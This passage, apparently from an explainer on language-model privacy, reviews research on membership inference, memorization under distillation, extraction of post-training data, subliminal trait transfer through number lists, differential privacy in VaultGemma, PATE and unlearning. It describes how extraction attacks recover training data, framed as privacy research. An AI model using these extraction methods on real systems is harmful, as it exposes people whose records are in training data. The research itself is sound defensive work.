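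The attacker must already have the case and the notes, so the attack reveals only that the institution used them. The main version of the attack also needs token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold, but Lu and colleagues found some leakage from text alone.

### How much memorized text passes to the student

Two studies of memorized text seem to contradict each other. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, found that distillation reduces memorization by more than half. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, found that distillation increases memorization.

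Borkar and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million web passages. They then trained two smaller models on the same passages, a baseline trained in the ordinary way and a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities. The standard 50-token extraction test succeeded on 0.33 percent of the passages for the teacher, 0.17 percent for the baseline and 0.07 percent for the student. The student memorized only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorized but the baseline hadn't.

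The researchers think this happens because ordinary training pushes a model to give the actual next word a high probability, even in a passage that is hard to predict, while a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities can still give that word a low one. Another student, trained on text the teacher generated, memorized just as little overall but picked up 50 of the 1,955 passages, nearly three times as many as the student that matched probabilities.

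Dankers and Raunak trained student translation models on original sentences paired with the teacher's translations instead of the human ones. The students still reproduced the human translations 3.4 percent more often than models of the same size trained directly on them. Among the translations reproduced, the share that the students could produce from an incomplete sentence was 57 percent higher than for the directly trained models. One student wrote "Trinidad and Tobago national football team" for a Polish phrase that the researchers had cut off before the word for football.

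The difference in tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. A short sentence has only a few good translations, and the teacher's matched the human one 18 percent of the time, so the student still saw many of the human translations. A web passage can continue in many more ways, and the teacher model in Borkar's study rarely reproduced the original continuation. It is less clear why the translation student copied more than the ordinary model, but the teacher's translations may have been more regular than human ones and so easier to learn.

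Neither study directly tests the hospital's plan, because both students trained on at least part of the teacher's original data. Zhang and colleagues did keep the data separate, and they report that students memorize "11.35% of the same samples" as their teachers. This means only that the student reproduced as many tokens as the teacher did for 11.35 percent of the records, which could be just a few tokens per record.

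Borkar and colleagues also found a fairly easy precaution. They identified nearly all the passages that a student would memorize by measuring, before distillation, how compressible each passage was and how well the teacher predicted it. When they removed the 706 passages that their student had memorized and trained a new student, it memorized only four. At the false-alarm rate in their test, screening a million passages would also flag about 2,000 harmless ones, which a developer could easily do without. But this precaution protects only the data used for distillation, not the teacher's training data, which contains the hospital's private records.

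The risks of memorization and membership inference can also be highest on different tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that membership was easiest to infer for creative writing and brainstorming, while students memorized most from classification tasks and questions about a supplied text. Even if a developer checks a student and finds no copied text, the student may still reveal who was in the data.

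### Recovering a model's post-training data

Developers spend heavily on post-training questions, solutions and examples because these teach a model useful skills, and a model can leak this data too. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo 2, whose developer has published both the model and its training data.

The researchers had the 13-billion-parameter version write whole conversations, including the user's part. It had learned the format of a conversation in post-training, so it tended to produce questions and answers like those in its post-training data. They collected a million samples and compared each with the real data.

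Comparing the texts letter by letter revealed few matches. In one case, the model reproduced a maths problem and its solution but changed some of the wrong multiple-choice options, which put the text below the usual threshold for a match. Barbero and colleagues therefore used software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers, and counted two texts as a match if their lists were very similar. They estimated that letter-by-letter comparison had missed at least nine-tenths of the recoverable data.

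They then trained a 7-billion-weight base model on about 930,000 of the extracted samples and another copy on the original data:

| Test | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| IFE (following instructions) | 66.2% | 50.3% |

Models trained on the extracted data did about as well on most tests as models trained on the original, but much worse at following instructions. This suggests that a distiller may partly be training on the teacher's original data without knowing it. It doesn't show how much of the extracted data was memorized, because new questions and answers from a good teacher can also train a student well.

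The method also recovered questions used in reinforcement learning, some of them word for word. This surprised the researchers, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving problems, not reciting them. For some questions, training had raised the model's probability of writing them from about one in 100 billion to one in 100,000.

Barbero and colleagues tested only open models. Their approach doesn't work directly on commercial services, because those services control the format of a conversation. The looser standard for a match makes sense for maths problems, which are still useful for training with different numbers, but not for private details, since a phone number with different digits doesn't expose anyone.

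### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A developer might filter a teacher's answers before training the student, in case the answers leak private information. But experiments on what Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning in 2025 show that filters can miss things no reader would notice.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. In the original work, this filter removed 23 to 38 percent of the data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). A student model trained on the remaining numbers may then name the cat as its favourite animal much more often than before.

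Cloud and colleagues found that this worked when the teacher and student came from the same starting model, and generally not otherwise. A model with only two weights shows why the starting point could matter. Suppose both weights start at 1, and the model's answer to an ordinary question is their sum, while its answer to a question about cats is the first weight alone. Training the teacher to love cats changes its weights to 1.2 and 1.1, so its answer to the ordinary question rises from 2 to 2.3. Training a student with the original weights to match that answer raises both its weights to 1.15, which also moves its answer about cats closer to the teacher's 1.2. In a network with different starting weights, the same answers may depend on quite different connections, so learning to match the teacher on ordinary questions needn't bring the student closer to it on cats.

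Shared starting weights turn out to help a great deal without being essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal. They counted how many students favoured that animal more than any student in a comparison group did, and measured how far its probability had risen in those cases:

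| What the teacher and student shared | Students above the whole comparison group | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| The same starting model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not the order of pre-training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| The order of pre-training data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect depends on the training conditions. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and it mostly disappeared when they changed the model's system prompt between training and testing. Tang and colleagues found it with full fine-tuning, though in a much smaller model.

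Filtering the numbers more strictly might not help. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. The random numbers still passed on 40 to 92 percent of the preference in one family of models and 5 to 36 percent in another, though no single list contained anything suspicious to remove. A filter that deletes names and addresses from a teacher's answers is still worth using because it stops the student from training on those details directly, but the filtered answers may still carry other information about the teacher.

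These experiments don't show that private records pass to a student in the same way. A preference for cats is a general tendency that affects many of the teacher's answers, whereas a ten-digit phone number is one of ten billion possibilities. None of the experiments recovered anything so specific. The red parrot example is closer to the hospital's problem, since it shows that unrelated examples can reveal whether one record was in the training data. The risk from subliminal learning is probably greatest when a developer distils a model into a student with the same starting weights. A rival distilling someone else's commercial model usually has to start from a different model.

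## Training with a privacy guarantee: the VaultGemma model

Distillation and filtering usually reduce leakage, but nobody can say in advance by how much. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on leakage by changing the training so that no single record has much effect on the finished model. Google used it in 2025 to train the language model VaultGemma. The limit protects text that appears once in the training data much better than text that appears many times, and training this way makes the model considerably less capable.

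### The definition

Suppose a hospital trains a model on a dataset D that includes Anna's record, and let D′ be the same dataset without it. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every such pair of datasets, in either order, and every set S of possible results. M(D) is the model that training on D produces. It differs from one run to the next because the training includes random noise, and P is the probability over that randomness. S can be any outcome that Anna wants to avoid, such as a model that gives her diagnosis to anyone who asks.

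The number ε limits how much her record can change the probability of such an outcome, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. Suppose a model trained without her record would have a 1 percent chance of guessing her diagnosis correctly. At ε = 2, adding her record can raise this to at most e² × 1 percent, or 7.4 percent, plus δ. *DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021) compares the effect to letting each person opt out of the dataset.

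The number δ allows for rare failures and must be tiny. A procedure that picked one of a million patients at random and published her whole record would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = one in a million. Developers therefore usually aim for a δ of roughly one divided by the number of records, or less.

### What an attacker can learn

The definition also limits membership inference. By Bayes' rule, an attacker who examines the model multiplies the odds that Anna's record was in the training data by the probability of getting this model with her record divided by the probability of getting it without. If δ is negligible, this ratio is at most e^ε. If the model was trained with ε = 2, an attacker who starts with even odds can reach odds of at most 7.39 to 1, or a probability of 88 percent (7.39/8.39).

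| ε | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

These limits hold for every possible attack, even if the attacker has the model's weights and knows every other record. An experiment with LiRA or another membership test measures only how well that test works. Most real attacks do much worse than the limits allow.

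The guarantee protects a specific secret better than it hides whether a record was in the training data. If a model that never saw Anna's ten-digit phone number would produce it with a probability of one in ten billion, a model trained on it once at ε = 2 would produce it with a probability of at most about 7 in ten billion, plus δ.

### How private training works

The standard method is DP-SGD, which Abadi, Chu and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, combined with a careful way of measuring the total privacy loss. Each training step goes as follows:

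1. The software picks a random batch of records. Every record has the same small chance of being in it.
2. It calculates a separate gradient of the model's error for each record, with one number for each weight.
3. It clips the gradients. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, the software scales it down to length C.
4. It adds the gradients together, adds random noise from a bell curve to each number in the total, and divides by the batch size.
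5. It adjusts the weights using this noisy average and updates its count of the privacy lost so far.

Suppose a model has two weights, the batch contains two records and C is 1. The gradient (3, 4) has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so clipping divides it by 5.

| | First weight | Second weight | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's gradient | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Anna's gradient after clipping | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
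| Ben's gradient, already short enough | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.4 | |
| Random noise, with a standard deviation of 1 | +0.7 | −1.1 | |
| Noisy total | 1.6 | −0.7 | |
| Noisy average | 0.8 | −0.35 | |

If the learning rate is 0.1, the first weight falls by 0.08 and the second rises by 0.035. Removing Anna's record would have changed the total by at most 1 in length. Noise of that size makes it hard to tell from the result whether her record was in the batch. The noise also made the second weight rise when it should have fallen, since the true average gradient for that weight was +0.2.

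Every training step reveals slightly more about the records, so ε grows during training. How tightly ε can be bounded depends on the accounting method. In one example from Abadi and colleagues, each batch contained 1 percent of the records and training made 100 passes through the data, with δ at one in 100,000. The best earlier method gave an upper bound of 9.34 on ε, while their new method, the moments accountant, gave 1.26. For an attacker who starts from even odds, the tighter bound lowers the limit on the attacker's confidence from 99.99 percent to 78 percent, although the noise and the finished model are the same. With four times as much training, the new bound rose only to 2.55.

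### Why private training needs large batches

The amount of noise depends on the clipping limit, not on the number of records in the batch. A larger batch therefore spreads the same noise over more records, and the noise in the average shrinks.

VaultGemma shows how large the batches have to be. Google added noise with a standard deviation of about 0.61 times the clipping limit and used batches of about 518,000 sequences, so the noise in the average was about 1.2 millionths of the limit for each weight. Across the model's billion weights, that noise has a total length of about 1.2 millionths × √1,000,000,000, or 4 percent of the limit. If Google had added the same noise to batches of 1,000 sequences, the noise in the average would be about 19 times as long as the longest possible average gradient, and the model would learn very little from each step.

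The same calculation suggests why models trained with differential privacy should be small. Quadrupling the number of weights doubles the length of the noise vector, but clipping still limits the gradient to the same maximum length.

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out how best to balance these factors. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights at 18 levels of noise. The models' errors depended mainly on their size, the number of training steps and the ratio of noise to batch size. Privacy accounting gives that ratio for any choice of ε, dataset and batch size, so the researchers could compare many training plans without carrying them out.

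When training used 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model had about 100 million weights, compared with about 10 billion for an ordinary one. Private models also needed far more text for their size. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per weight, but for ε between 1 and 10 the best ratio was typically between 1,000 and 100,000. VaultGemma's 100,000 training steps processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per weight.

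More computing power doesn't always improve a model trained with a privacy guarantee. With records from 100 million people and ε = 1, improvement nearly stopped at a model size of 114 million weights. McKenna and colleagues estimate that the best model size for a billion people's records, with a loose privacy guarantee (ε of about 10), would be a billion weights. Ordinary training could support a model about 20 times that size with only twice as many examples.

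### What Google built

Google released VaultGemma's weights in September 2025. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), describes a model with one billion weights, trained on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as the earlier Gemma 2 27B. The model's privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in nine billion. With some improvements, the scaling laws predicted the model's final training loss to within 1 percent.

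The guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words. Google's software split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so a sequence might contain part of one person's medical file or posts by several people. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) acknowledge that protecting all of a user's data together would be better when a developer knows which data belong to whom. Web text rarely comes with that information.

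Google checked VaultGemma for memorization by running the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million training samples. VaultGemma reproduced none of them, even when the test allowed about 10 percent of the tokens to differ. Every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison reproduced some.

### What the guarantee cost

VaultGemma's page on Hugging Face, *vaultgemma 1b*, lists seven standard tests. The table compares its scores on five of them with those of Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019:

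| Test | VaultGemma (1B) | Gemma 3 (1B) | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing the right ending for a passage) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 68.0% | 77.4% | 70.5% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) | 62.0% | 68.8% | 61.8% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and McKenna say VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. That slightly overstates its result on HellaSwag, where GPT-2 scored almost 9 points higher. The comparison with Gemma 3 probably overstates how much the privacy guarantee reduced performance, because Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe.

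The largest gap is in general knowledge, where a model has to remember particular facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4 percent for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1 percent, even though the Wikipedia articles were written after it was trained. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43.2 percent, well above GPT-2's 27.7 but well below Gemma 3's 51.9.

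Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads the model's probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones, so the model often states something false rather than just leaving out what it failed to learn. In a hospital, a model that gives the wrong drug dose could be more dangerous than one that gives no dose at all.

Repetition helps a private model learn a fact, but the model may need many repetitions. In a small experiment with invented facts, GPT-2 learned none of them at ε of 13 or below, even when each fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the training data. The thresholds would probably be lower with batches as large as VaultGemma's.

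### Is there a larger private model?

VaultGemma still appears to be the largest openly released language model with private pre-training. Google DeepMind's product page, *VaultGemma*, mentions only the one-billion-weight version. The largest commercial models have hundreds or thousands of times as many weights. In the June 2026 talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) focused on private fine-tuning but still used VaultGemma as the example of private training at production scale.

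One obstacle to larger models is choosing the training settings. Developers normally find a good learning rate on a small model and transfer it to a large one. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) showed that the usual transfer rules fail when privacy noise dominates the gradients. The paper's new rules keep the ratio of noise to useful signal the same in every layer, and they worked in tests on models up to the GPT-2 family. Nobody has yet shown that they work at the scale of a leading commercial model.

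### Text that appears more than once

If a fact appears in k sequences, the guarantee for all k together has an ε of k times the original, because each sequence can multiply the probability of an outcome by another e^ε. The total δ grows too. For VaultGemma, the protection weakens quickly:

| Sequences containing the same phone number | Combined ε | Highest belief that the number was in the data, starting from 50% | Highest chance of producing the number, if a lucky guess has a chance of one in ten billion |
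|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% | About 1 in a billion |
| 2 | 4 | 98% | About 6 in a billion |
| 5 | 10 | 99.995% | About 3 in a million |
| 12 | 24 | Practically 100% | No limit |

The *VaultGemma* report states that the privacy guarantee counts repeated sequences separately. Google's training mixture repeated some documents up to seven times, though most sources contributed each document fewer than three times. The guarantee also doesn't cover the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, because Google reused one it had built without differential privacy.

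In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on more than 14,000 passages that each appeared at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6 percent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 percent for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7 percent for a Llama model with a billion weights. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8 percent. One passage it reproduced was a long code of random-looking characters, whose second half it could hardly have produced by chance.

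This is consistent with both Google's result and the privacy guarantee. Google sampled its passages evenly from the training data, where most text is rare, while Diwan and colleagues chose repeated passages because models are likely to memorize them. Their results show that "no detectable memorization" is true of typical passages but not of all passages.

The researchers also asked VaultGemma for people's contact details 200 times, and two answers matched real people. Without access to the training data, they couldn't tell whether the model had memorized these details, and they don't present the matches as evidence of memorization.

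### Fine-tuning on new private data

VaultGemma's guarantee covers only its pre-training data. If a hospital fine-tunes the model on patients' records in the ordinary way, the guarantee does not protect those patients. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) demonstrated this in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* by adding 800 email addresses and phone numbers to a fine-tuning dataset, repeating each between 1 and 50 times. They then gave the fine-tuned model the text that preceded each detail and checked whether it produced that detail.

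After ordinary fine-tuning, VaultGemma revealed 6.3 percent of the details that had appeared 20 times and 45.8 percent of those that had appeared 50 times. Other models revealed details after fewer repetitions. A Llama model with a billion weights revealed 64.4 percent of the details that had appeared only 10 times.

With private fine-tuning at ε = 5, none of the four models revealed anything in 9,600 tests. Clipping the gradients without adding noise was much less reliable. It delayed extraction from the Llama model, but that model still revealed every detail that had appeared 50 times. Another model revealed more of them with clipping than without it.

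The formal guarantee can't fully explain this success. For a detail that appears 50 times, the combined ε is 250, which is far too high to rule out extraction. The noise evidently protects against the attacks Noor and colleagues tried better than the guarantee ensures, but a stronger attack might extract more.

Private fine-tuning also made the models much less accurate. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Gemma 2 2B's accuracy fell from 86.5 to 73.8 percent and the Llama model's from 78.8 to 47.4 percent. VaultGemma's fell from 54.1 to 32.4 percent, about the same as guessing among the three possible answers. A hospital that starts with VaultGemma to protect the pre-training data and then fine-tunes it privately may end up with a model too weak to use.

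Conversely, privately fine-tuning an ordinary model protects the hospital's patients but not any data the model memorized in pre-training. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

### Prompts, abilities and the developer's access

Differential privacy in training doesn't protect information that a user or an application puts in the prompt. If a hospital's software adds Anna's file to a prompt, even VaultGemma can copy her diagnosis into the answer.

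Developers can add noise to the lookup instead, but this quickly makes it useless. In one test in *ScoreShield* (2026), a model with 12 billion weights answered 55.5 percent of questions correctly with an ordinary search of a document collection. With a private search at ε = 1, it scored 39.4 percent, below the baseline of 46.4 percent. Accuracy recovered almost fully at ε = 100, but a guarantee that weak is practically meaningless. Ramesh and colleagues add that a guarantee remains hard to maintain over many queries, since every answer uses up some of the privacy budget.

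Private training also does not prevent distillation. It aims to hide individual records while keeping the general skills that a distiller wants. A rival could train a student model on a privately trained model's answers as easily as on any other model's. The original privacy guarantee would also cover the student, as long as the student learned about the records only through the privately trained model.

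The developer can normally read the records and could fail to add the promised noise. An enclave can help with both problems. In October 2026, Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* announced a system that uses secure hardware on Google's servers to learn from data on many people's devices, with privacy guarantees that outsiders can verify.

### PATE: distillation that protects the data

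Ordinary distillation can pass on information about the teacher's training data, as the red parrot experiment showed. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) designed PATE, a form of distillation with a privacy guarantee, in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*.

Suppose a hospital has 100,000 private skin photographs with diagnoses. It divides them into 250 groups of 400 and trains a separate teacher model on each group. The teachers then vote on the label for each public photograph. If 180 vote "harmless" and 70 vote "suspicious", the software adds random noise to both totals, perhaps making them 192 and 61, and releases only the winning label. The hospital trains a student model on the public photographs with these labels, then releases the student and keeps the teachers secret.

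Anna's photograph is in only one group, so it can change only one teacher's vote. The totals would then be 179 and 71, and the noise easily hides that difference. PATE draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak than a bell curve, with a scale of 1/γ. Each answer then has an ε of 2γ, and T answers together have an ε of at most

4Tγ² + 2γ√(2T ln(1/δ))

With γ = 0.05 and δ at one in 100,000, one answer adds 0.1 to the privacy loss. The loss for a hundred answers is at most 5.8, less than the 10 that simple addition would give, but for a thousand it can reach 25. The student therefore has to learn from few labels, so it also trains on unlabeled public photographs. Anyone can then query the trained student without adding to the privacy loss, whereas every answer taken directly from the teachers would increase it.

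PATE suits tasks with a short list of possible answers. It is hard to use for a chatbot, because 250 teachers would almost never write the same paragraph. They could vote on each token, but a 200-token answer would then need 200 votes. Splitting the data also leaves each teacher with few examples, and training all the teachers adds to the cost.

### Private synthetic data

A developer can also train a text generator privately on real records and have it write synthetic ones. Staff can read, label and share the synthetic records, or use them for ordinary training, without weakening the guarantee. *DP-RFT* (2026) proposes using reinforcement learning to train such generators. The main problem is accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with six billion weights to write articles about AI, and 37.7 percent of its claims were correct without privacy, 33.8 percent at ε = 16 and 31.6 percent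 at ε = 8. When people checked some of the better articles, the source supported 54 percent of the claims without privacy and 32 percent at ε = 16. Synthetic patient records may therefore be good enough for testing software but a poor source of medical facts. Like VaultGemma, these generators also give weaker protection to details that appear in many records.

### Machine unlearning

Unlearning attempts to remove a record's influence after training. To avoid the expense of retraining, most methods adjust the existing weights until the model no longer appears to retain the material. It is hard to tell whether the information is gone or the model has only stopped producing it in response to the test questions. Thaker and colleagues, in a 2025 position paper cited by *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026), call the standard tests "weak measures of progress". They found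 that small changes to the questions could bring back supposedly forgotten information. Researchers are still developing better checks, and Google Research published a new framework for auditing unlearning in June 2026. Differential privacy avoids part of the problem, because a model trained with it already behaves much as if any one record had never been there. But a developer has to choose it before training, so Suno can't use it to remove six songs from an existing model.
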